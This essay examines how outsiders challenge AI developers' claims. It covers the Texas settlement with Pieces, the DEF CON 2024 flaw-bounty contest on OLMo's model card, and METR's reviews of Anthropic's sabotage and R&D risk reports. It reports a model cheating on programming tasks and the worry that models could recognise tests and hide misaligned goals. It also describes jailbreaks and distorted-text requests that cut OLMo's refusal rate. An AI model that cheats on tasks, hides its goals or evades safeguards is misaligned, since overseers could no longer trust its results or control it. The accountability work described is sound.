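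On 18 September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. His office alleged that the company's advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and "may have violated" the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, 2024). It also said that Pieces had potentially put patients at risk (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024).

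In the settlement, Pieces denied any violation. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the rate was the agreement's "sole focus", and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the state about future conduct. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement.

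Under the agreement's main terms, when Pieces uses a metric in advertising, it must either clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metric means and how it calculates it, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* lists the definition first among the required disclosures. Paxton's office also said that Pieces would make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on its products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

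These terms would make a future claim easier to challenge, because a reader could see whether "severe" covered a wrong drug dose or only errors that the company's reviewers chose to count. If Pieces used an auditor instead, readers would have to trust the auditor. Pieces could also comply by advertising no error rate, which would leave hospitals with less information than before. The agreement lasts five years, until about September 2029, though the state could release Pieces after one year at the company's request.

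### Replication compared with regulation

The Michigan researchers could not force Epic to change its information sheet or stop supplying the model, and Epic was free to dispute their paper. Epic eventually fixed several of the faults they had identified, perhaps because hospitals were paying attention, but each customer still had to decide whether to switch. Texas, by contrast, used a general consumer law to obtain an enforceable commitment from Pieces. California now has a law that specifically bans frontier AI developers from making misleading safety statements.

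However, the public learned much more about Epic's model than about Pieces' product. Wong and colleagues published an accuracy figure, its confidence interval and their definition of sepsis, so Epic could dispute the method and other hospitals could repeat the test. The Texas settlement established no hallucination rate, and neither the allegation that Pieces' rate was "likely inaccurate" nor the company's denial settles whether it was right. A hospital choosing a product in 2024 could not tell from the settlement whether Pieces made severe errors once in 100,000 summaries or once in 1,000.

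Replication also depends on access, which the Michigan team had because its hospital was an Epic customer and held the patients' records. Singh and colleagues had also tested another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, and found that it worked as well as the company claimed, so they were not simply looking for faults. A regulator has less reason to publish such a result because it usually investigates claims it already suspects are false.

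The two approaches would work better together. If a regulator had required Epic to publish its definition of sepsis, hospitals would have known before buying the model that its AUC measured agreement with billing codes and clinicians' own timing. Texas could have found out whether Pieces' published figure was true if it had paired its disclosure terms with a test on a random sample of summaries, run by one of the hospitals that already held the charts.

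## The 2024 DEF CON contest that paid for showing where a model card was wrong

Epic and Pieces had not agreed in advance to any procedure for challenging their figures. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, tried one on its open language model, OLMo. At DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas, 495 people looked for places where OLMo's model card was wrong or incomplete. They filed 200 reports, and a panel that included people from OLMo's own safety programme judged them (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). The panel paid out $7,400 and amended the card.

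The contest, Generative Red Team 2, tested a procedure that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) had proposed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Sven Cattell also founded AI Village, the group that ran the contest.

### What Coordinated Flaw Disclosure takes from software security

Software companies have had a settled way of handling security holes for about 30 years. A researcher who finds one tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes the finding. MITRE manages a public catalogue of known holes, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and handles disputes. Many organisations can add entries for software they are responsible for.

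AI had nothing comparable. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers found that a simple repetitive request could make ChatGPT output people's names, email addresses and phone numbers. They gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing. In Goldman (2024), *World’s biggest hacker fest spotlights AI’s soaring importance*, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argued that people heard about such bugs only because OpenAI and Google were big and famous, and that someone who found a bug in a small startup's model could only post about it on Twitter.

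Cattell and colleagues could not reuse the software procedure unchanged, because CVE covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that is biased against some group may have no such weakness. Users also expect a model to make mistakes. A report that one unwanted email got through a spam filter is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Some errors, though, are so bad that a developer would want to hear about a single case.

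They therefore defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour that goes beyond the intent and scope the model's developer has documented. The same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and not in another, depending on what each developer wrote.

For this to work, the card has to contain much more information than usual. Cattell and colleagues want it to cover the whole system, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the developer states what the system is for and gives measurable targets. One of their examples is a malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 on the data of each customer with more than 100 devices. Under "scope", the developer lists known problems it cannot or will not fix in the next year, which nobody can then report as flaws.

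A developer could abuse this by promising little and excluding a lot. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the card of the French company Mistral, which they call too sparse for their process. To address this, they propose a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, the developer has to add that purpose to the card and accept reports about it, even if it never intended the use. They don't specify how many people are enough, and at first each company would identify the common uses of its own model. A developer that didn't want to be accountable for medical advice could therefore delay recognizing it as a common use.

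Anyone who found a flaw would send the developer a set of inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these contradict the card. The developer would check whether the examples support the argument and whether the behaviour falls outside the card. It could reject the report or ask for more data. After a rejection, the challenger could appeal to an independent panel, which could ask the developer for confidential data and decide the dispute without publishing it. Cattell and colleagues write that the developer "should not have sole authority" over whether an issue counts, especially when nobody else can verify it.

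The last component is automated verification, in which software would rerun the submitted examples to confirm the problem and keep rerunning them after a fix in case a later version brought the problem back. This matters most for models that people use over the internet, since users often can't tell which version they're using and can't reproduce a problem after the developer has changed the model.

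The proposed process was untested when the contest began. One of the proposal's authors wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that this was the main reason the paper did not discuss the drawbacks.

### Writing a card that could be wrong

AI Village had held a larger contest in 2023, in which more than 2,000 people tried to make leading models, including GPT-4, misbehave. One bad answer was enough to score. In 2024, it asked for datasets that showed a statistical tendency, because models are partly random and a developer can dismiss a single bad answer as a fluke.

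The organisers then found that they had no card to test. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) explains that cards for language models usually report benchmark scores without stating what the model is for. OLMo came with a filter, WildGuard, which had published scores on toxicity, self-harm and other hazards. A social network could not tell from those scores whether WildGuard could replace its human moderators in South Africa. The contest defined a flaw as behaviour that departs from the developer's stated intent, so a model whose card states no intent has no flaws under that definition.

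The Allen Institute and the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, wrote a new card that combined the benchmarks with a section on intended uses. The card presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and WildGuard as a safeguard against harmful uses. It also included figures that participants could test, such as a refusal rate of at least 95% for toxic questions about members of minority groups.

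McGregor and colleagues admit that they made the claims "intentionally lofty and unachievable", and the organisers left gaps for participants to find. This made for a good exercise, but the number of successful reports is weak evidence of how many errors an ordinary card contains.

### What a report had to show

Participants sent prompts to the model through a website or with Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They then argued in writing that the results contradicted the card or revealed something missing from it.

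AI Village's *Rubric* told the judges to grade each report on significance, consistency and evidence. For significance, they asked whether the report described a violation that warranted changing the card or the model. For consistency, they asked whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour. For evidence, they looked at how much data there was, how the participant had sampled it, and what they had done to it.

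The ideal report described a violation that no published evaluation covered. AI Village warned that anyone who disputed an existing result would face a higher standard of proof. The higher standard was a sensible way to save time, since a benchmark result already has some data to support it. But it also made it easier to win by filling a gap in the card than by disproving one of its scores.

The rubric gave an example of a test that might hide a failure. HarmBench, one of the benchmarks the card relied on, checks for copyright infringement by asking a model for the lyrics of named songs. AI Village suggested giving the model the first two verses instead and seeing whether it continued correctly. A model could score well on HarmBench by refusing the direct request, yet still reproduce the lyrics when given the opening verses.

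In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel also suggested picking a hazardous use, such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive, and measuring where the model was unsafe. Participants could look for groups the benchmarks ignored, such as the Māori, or break down an average score to find people for whom the model worked much worse. The panel's basic rule was to pay the bounty if the documentation changed.

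The judges asked one participant to quote the incorrect sentence in the model card, give the failure rate it implied (X) and the rate observed (Y), and calculate the relative increase, (Y − X)/X. For example, if the card implied that the model failed to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a participant measured 30%, the increase would be 200%.

By the second day, a serious report needed at least 20 prompts, and the judges recommended 100 or more. At the usual 5% significance level, a random sample of 20 prompts would detect a doubling of a 10% failure rate only about 37% of the time, compared with about 87% for a sample of 100. The prompts also had to differ from each other, because running one prompt 100 times shows how reliably that prompt works but not whether the model has a wider problem.

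The platform recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the harmless answers and submit only the bad ones. Judges checked some of the reports against this record and found several whose arguments did not match the data. But the log could not make the prompts representative, because participants chose what to ask.

### The new rules after half a day

Most early reports contained only a single prompt that had produced a bad answer. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that these did not impress the judges because, even if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, someone who keeps guessing will find a failure after about 100 attempts on average.

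In response, the organisers raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report showing that the card needed changing. They also created a $50 tier for a valid prompt that violated the card but did not yet support a general revision. The judges reassessed all the earlier reports under these rules and paid more than 20 bounties.

Most of those bounties went to jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Participants could mass-produce these and collect $50 for each, so the organisers stopped accepting them for the lower tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it revealed a systematic weakness.

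The organisers also began to require reports in English because the judges had struggled to grade samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. This made grading manageable but excluded evidence that the filter worked less well in other languages. A developer that sells a model worldwide could hardly justify refusing such evidence.

### How many reports succeeded

McGregor and colleagues do not say how many of the 200 reports the panel accepted, but the panel paid out $7,400 of its $10,000 prize pool. At $500 for each report that justified changing the card, that would cover at most 14 such reports, or 7% of the total. The real number was probably lower, since the money also paid for the $50 bounties.

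The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the problem was not significant enough. The most common reason was that the participant had given one example of a known type of failure. Many participants then revised their reports, so rejection at this stage was often not final.

### The winning report

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report and described the work on CSET's website. Shea-Blymyer began with a jailbreak, and the judges asked for more statistical detail before awarding it a bounty. The request for "flaws" on the second day was confusing at first, because security researchers usually look for vulnerabilities. After talking to an organiser and reading Cattell and colleagues' paper, Shea-Blymyer realised that the target was the model card.

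The card did not mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research, and tried to get OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. It often did, but someone had to read each answer closely to decide whether it was wrong.

Shea-Blymyer then found that answers were much easier to grade when the question asked about something that didn't exist. One prompt asked OLMo to summarise a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" for a case about food trucks. No such bill exists, so any summary had to be invented. OLMo wrote a summary that included a bill number.

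Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts of this kind, with statistics on how often each worked. The judges replied that the report was close to earning the larger bounty but needed 20 different prompts, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more about other fictitious legal documents. The panel accepted the report and added a warning to the card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

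The report was good evidence that OLMo would invent law when a user asked about something that didn't exist. It did not measure how often OLMo gets ordinary legal questions wrong, since few people ask about imaginary bills. The panel didn't need that figure, because a warning against relying on the model for legal advice requires less evidence than a claimed error rate and does little harm if it is overcautious.

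The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation, but participants did not see it. The card they saw could be read as supporting legal advice because its claims covered all common uses. Anyone who relied on the card alone would have been misled, so the report deserved its prize even though the developer already knew about the problem.

McGregor and colleagues write that the new warning "substantially reduces the likelihood" that responsible users will repeat the mistakes of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up. That is optimistic, because a warning in a model card helps only people who read it.

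### What a newcomer found hard

Dustin Farley had reported security holes in websites but was fairly new to language models. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes going to the panel's table on the first day to ask what a model card was, why something might be missing from one, and whether a report required knowledge of statistics.

Farley struggled most with understanding how much data the judges wanted. After submitting six reports on Friday, Farley stayed up until three in the morning running 20 prompts 25 times each, but the judges asked for more. They wanted to know what worked, what worked better and what didn't work at all. On Saturday, staff from the UK institute taught Farley to use a programming notebook that could run 100 or more prompts automatically. Farley had been reluctant to learn it, but a judge pointed out that setting it up for a $500 bounty and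 arguing over a $50 one might each take half a day.

Farley won two bounties of $500, seven of $50 and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. The total of $2,350 was nearly a third of all the money paid out. One report failed because Farley ran out of time to count the results. Farley's main suggestion for the next contest was that the organisers publish an example of a good report.

One of the $500 reports led to a new entry in the card, according to which distorting the text of a malicious request could reduce OLMo's refusal rate from the nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. That would roughly triple the share of such requests that got past the safeguards. The original 90% may still have been correct for requests in plain English, so Farley had not necessarily refuted it. But a company deciding whether to use OLMo now knew that the figure would not hold against a user trying to get round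 the safeguards.

McGregor and colleagues evidently tell the same story about an unnamed security engineer. They believe the engineer would have given up without the $50 bounties, and would not have produced the better reports if the panel had kept paying for single jailbreaks.

### A developer judging challenges to its own card

The panel's members came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, which both worked on OLMo's safety programme. The panel was supposed to act like a company deciding whether to fix or disclose a problem. Volunteer ombudspeople took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports.

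AI Village had promised that independent experts would settle disputes, as Cattell and colleagues had proposed. McGregor and colleagues mention no appeals. Participants may not have needed them, because they could walk up to the table and argue. Either way, the contest provides almost no evidence on whether an independent panel would stop a developer from rejecting a valid report.

The Allen Institute had little reason to find fault with the sample. It had volunteered for the contest and already published far more about its models than most developers do. Admitting that OLMo gave bad legal advice cost it $500 and meant adding another warning to the card. A company that sold a legal assistant might lose customers or face lawsuits after the same admission, so it would be much more tempted to dispute the sample.

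The rule changes show how much power such a panel has. At DEF CON the organisers and judges used it fairly generously, for example by reconsidering every earlier report. A company could make similar changes to exclude an embarrassing type of challenge, and could say with some justification that its reviewers were overwhelmed. An outside body should therefore have to approve any new restriction, or at least hear appeals against it.

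Some decisions also required judgement. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted the information. Some religious images are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. It is hard to show that a developer has decided such a case wrongly, so a biased panel could make many unfair decisions without being caught.

While judging reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard's setup was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, so many of the reports described a weakness in how the organisers had connected the two models. Participants could see the failures but had no way to identify the cause. To find such a cause in a closed commercial product, an independent panel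 would need the right to inspect the setup.

Most of what is known about the contest comes from people with a stake in it. Judges, organisers and two of the people who devised the procedure co-wrote *To Err is AI*, and Shea-Blymyer and Farley both won prizes. Participants who gave up after a rejection might describe the panel less favourably.

### Too much work for the judges

McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a scientific paper and each decision to a small peer review. To save time, they began with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed. The judges still worked nonstop all weekend to assess the reports by hand, according to CSET (2024). They also ran what amounted to a help desk.

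Automation helped less than Cattell and colleagues had hoped. Inspect gave the reports a standard format, but the automatic scoring confused people more than it helped. AI Village had said after the first day that participants would need the programming interface to justify a change to the card, but most of the reports the panel accepted came through the simpler website. The contest was also too short to test whether rerunning old examples would catch flaws that returned in later versions.

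McGregor and colleagues recommend giving participants a way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, which they call the most powerful improvement available. Without it, the judges had to work through free-text explanations. They also want a reputation system to filter out people who repeatedly submit bad reports, and a public database of reports to provide examples and reduce duplicates. They argue that a developer should ask mainly for evidence of systematic violations but still offer limited rewards for single examples.

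Reputation filters would reduce the workload, but they favour people who already know the system. A strict filter might have excluded Farley, who submitted weak reports at first but went on to win the most money. Beginners can learn from rejected reports only if the developer keeps reading their later ones.

McGregor and colleagues advise developers to describe the whole system in the card, including its filters, and to list both supported and prohibited uses. Developers usually promote a model as general and then disclaim particular uses as problems emerge, as the panel did with legal advice. If a card listed only the uses that the developer had tested, readers would know that everything else was at their own risk. They add that a developer should consider prohibiting any use for which it lacks the experts to judge reports. The panel had legal experts available, but a model with millions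 of users would attract reports about medicine, engineering and dozens of other fields.

They also call for legal protection for people who test models independently, whether or not the developer has a reporting programme. DEF CON's participants were invited to look for flaws, but someone who finds one in a commercial chatbot may not have been.

The panel amended the card as promised and published a comparison of the old and new versions. Improvements to the model were left for later, and McGregor and colleagues say the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard will benefit from the reports.

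At least one organiser of both the 2023 and 2024 contests came away doubting that individual companies could run such a process. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an essay by that organiser, concludes that judging reports against a documented "contract" does not scale. A report may show that the card is wrong, that the model is wrong, or that a benchmark has left something out, and each calls for a different correction. The essay proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests, from which developers could choose when writing a card. Others have since proposed common systems for filing and judging reports.

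The organisers had also assumed that the benchmarks behind OLMo's card were sound, but these turned out to have gaps, including in HarmBench's coverage of malicious code and copyright. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* announced that the next contest would pay participants for finding errors and omissions in the tests themselves.

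## METR's claim-by-claim reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The nonprofit evaluator METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports than participants in the DEF CON contest, who had only a model and its card to work from. Anthropic let METR read redacted passages and answered its questions. METR published reviews in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk in question was low or very low but thought parts of Anthropic's argument were weak. In May it also found that Anthropic had misreported the staff survey behind one of its ratings.

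### How METR rates a claim

METR first breaks a report into its main claims. Anthropic had already numbered some of these in its sabotage reports, but for the May review METR picked out five claims itself. METR then gives each claim up to three ratings, a method it first used in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps it could easily fill. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is realistic about the strength of its evidence. "Agreement" is METR's own view of whether the evidence, including any from outside the report, strongly supports the claim. METR can therefore agree with a claim while criticising Anthropic's case for it.

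METR also lists its individual objections and grades them by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion. METR lists no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

The October review covered Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft of the review. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic revised its report in the meantime. The published review doesn't list the problems that Anthropic fixed.

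METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Another assumption concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, which may become a less accurate record of the model's reasoning if training penalises what it writes there. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have found this error by reading the published text, and Anthropic seems not to have known about it until METR asked.

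METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak confirmation.

In March 2026 METR added a label for objections "resolved by private correspondence". One such objection concerned Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR at first considered this finding weak evidence because Anthropic had not analysed the cause of the change. Anthropic then privately gave METR some information about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers can't judge that information for themselves.

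### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

The March review covered a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". The argument rested on four general claims. METR rated the information adequate for all four but had doubts about the reasoning behind three.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
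| 1. A model trained with current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| 2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

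Claim 2 is easy to accept because it just describes what Anthropic found. It is reassuring only if the assessment would have detected dangerous goals. That depends on claim 3, which METR was uncertain about. METR expected that models could recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and might behave differently in them. It also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's own sets of long programming tasks. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than pursuing a dangerous goal, but METR thought it suggested that other problems might have gone unnoticed.

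Because METR rated the claims separately, readers can see which ones this doubt affected. Anthropic had described eight ways a model's sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and METR only "mostly" agreed with it about the three where its case relied on the alignment assessment. METR still accepted the overall rating, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

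METR also complained about a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. In the pilot report, Anthropic had made a more specific claim, that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than "tens of minutes" of autonomous work. METR could dispute this, and replied that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks with a very expensive setup, such as one that made 1,000 attempts and took a vote. METR did not think this would make the model dangerous. Claim 4 in the table mentions only "limits" and says that harmful actions would be "very difficult", so it is hard to say which task Opus 4.6 would have to complete to prove the claim wrong.

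METR therefore asked Anthropic to specify what abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in testable claims. It graded the lack of such claims as a significant issue. Anthropic revised its report, and METR withdrew this objection in the version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that covers the new text, but kept its general complaint about the lack of falsifiable predictions.

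Two of METR's other objections are about what could prove Anthropic wrong. One is that Anthropic never said how often a model would have to misbehave, or in what way, before the misbehavior counted as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, Anthropic could treat almost any amount of cheating as compatible with its conclusion. METR graded this objection as minor, which seems lenient.

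METR's other objection was that Anthropic's 2026 report left out a condition from the 2025 report. The 2025 assessment depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. An outsider could conceivably show that this condition no longer held, for example by pointing to a rival's announcement that its engineers relied on Claude. METR considered the omission significant and was still asking for the condition after the revision.

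### The survey of 16 staff

METR's May review covered the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and development, which might upset the balance of power between countries or speed up AI progress uncontrollably. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", mainly because it believed Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research.

Anthropic had previously relied on tests to rule out that a model was as good as an entry-level researcher, which required a score below a set threshold. But in the February report, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just above the threshold of 0.6. The test could therefore no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, though the score didn't prove that it could. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out this level of ability now required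 assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The main one was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding (the software around the model) and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Five of the 16 had originally given a different answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. These numbers were in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, so outsiders could have noticed the discrepancy. Anthropic had contacted the five afterwards and concluded that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

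In its March review, METR objected that Anthropic's summary somewhat overstated the result, but incorrectly wrote that all five respondents had changed their answers after the follow-up. While METR was preparing the May review, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different".

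METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states more accurately that one participant "did not directly answer the question" and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR graded the miscount as a significant issue with the adequacy of information.

The "below 50%" in METR's wording is a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest answer anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%. If all fifteen had believed the chance was 30%, the result would have looked the same. METR graded this as significant too, and suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

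The follow-up created another bias because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. If five people misunderstood the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it in the opposite direction, but nobody asked them. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that this pressure had been strong, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

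The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The question asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools, but Anthropic's report left out that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR considered these issues minor.

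METR also graded the small sample as a minor issue. Even if the 16 people had been a random sample and had all answered "no" without any follow-up, about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, since the chance of missing all of them would be 0.83^16, or about 5%. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but not the risk that employees are poor judges of the question. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

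In Anthropic's defence, the survey set a fairly low bar. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher might still be far from automating all of a company's research, so even 16 "yes" answers would not have shown that a catastrophe was likely. According to Anthropic, the participants explained their doubts by saying that the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks on its own and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These reasons are more useful than the vote because somebody could give the model such a task and see whether it failed.

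METR separately objected to Anthropic's use of the survey to argue that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D. METR's concern was that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become dangerously fast even if humans still chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, which METR thought was probably reasonable but wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly. METR agreed with four of the five claims it rated. It rated its agreement "uncertain" for the fifth, that a lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

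### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, but judged that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were no credible reports that anyone had used Opus 4.6 to automate a dangerous field of research, even though the model had been public for months. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which helped but were not enough on their own.

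Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its rating. Months of uneventful public use can show that a model was safe to release, but only after the company has released it. The survey might have produced the same reassuring sentence even if Opus 4.6 had been considerably more capable, because an employee could tick the lowest box while thinking the chance was almost one in two.

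The verdict also shows a weakness in METR's severity scale. An issue is critical only if it is likely to affect the key conclusion, and METR already had outside reasons to believe that conclusion. METR says that without those reasons it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the reply had been unsatisfactory. So the absence of critical issues doesn't mean that Anthropic proved its case. The column for analytical rigor, where METR found significant issues, is a better guide to whether the report justified its rating. The scale would be clearer if METR graded each flaw by how much it damages the report's own argument and counted outside evidence only in the agreement rating.

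The review was also slow, taking nine weeks from its start on 6 March to publication on 8 May. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and the finished reviews on 27 April. By 8 May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor METR's review covered.

### Why METR publishes two versions

Anthropic sees METR's objections before the public does and can correct its report in response. In 2026 METR published both its original and updated reviews, which lets readers see what had been wrong and makes them less likely to think that Anthropic ignored the objections. In March it reviewed the text of 11 February and a revised text that Anthropic had shared on 3 March. In May it reviewed the existing report and then wrote an updated review that assumed Anthropic would make certain changes. Both times METR recommended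 that people read the original review, because it covers the report as METR first received it.

In the March versions, Anthropic's rewriting resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument for claim 1 assumed misaligned goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning (training by reward), when they could also come from other stages of training. METR dropped this objection after the revision and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on claim 1. But it didn't change its ratings of claims 3 and 4. It thought several claims would remain weak without more analysis and experiments, which Anthropic could hardly have done in the few days between METR's draft and the revised text.

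The May versions show why the original matters. In the original, METR listed the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue. In its summary of the updated review, METR said it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and it explained the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. Someone who read only that summary would not learn that Anthropic had got the result of its main survey wrong.

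It is less clear whether Anthropic published the expected changes. In March, METR (2026) wrote that it expected the public sabotage report to be updated to resemble the text of 3 March. In May, METR said much the same about the R&D section. METR did not confirm in either announcement that a corrected report had appeared. It promised another review only if Anthropic's changes materially affected its opinions, so the lack of one would not show whether Anthropic had made them.

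This gap is serious because the updated reviews credit Anthropic for corrections that readers may be unable to find. METR could close it by adding a dated note after checking the public report. Anthropic could also record the corrections in the report itself, as it does in the changelogs of some of its other documents.

### Private evidence, redactions and the veto

METR could ask Anthropic questions that other outsiders couldn't, but it often had to trust the answers. In its October review, for example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Its reviews are therefore good for finding gaps and inconsistencies in an argument, but much less useful for detecting false information from the company.

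Some of the private evidence reflected badly on Anthropic. The company had published results for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments might contain mistakes. METR published both reactions, so readers learned that the results were doubtful, which they could not have known from Anthropic's report.

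METR also checks whether Anthropic's redactions are justified. It considers how much the company has removed, whether the stated reason is correct, whether the company's interests outweigh the public's, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions. METR thought disclosing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although some information in one of them could have been published with little harm. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as intellectual property, but one of those passages contained none and was only commercially sensitive. METR added that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

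The problem in the R&D section was that Anthropic left out material without marking the omissions. There were no redactions for METR to comment on, but Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests and on a survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to withhold this material. Readers can see where a passage has been blacked out, but nothing in the February report indicated that one person had not answered the question. Anthropic could probably have published the survey questions and an anonymous count of the answers without helping a competitor or an attacker. Anyone could then have spotted the 50% problem without waiting for METR.

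Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. Because the two had a nondisclosure agreement, the company checked each review for confidential information. In October, METR described an informal understanding that Anthropic would not use this check to approve conclusions about safety, and Anthropic requested no changes. In 2026, METR disclosed that Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication, which it did not use for the March or May review. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. Anthropic had no text removed in May.

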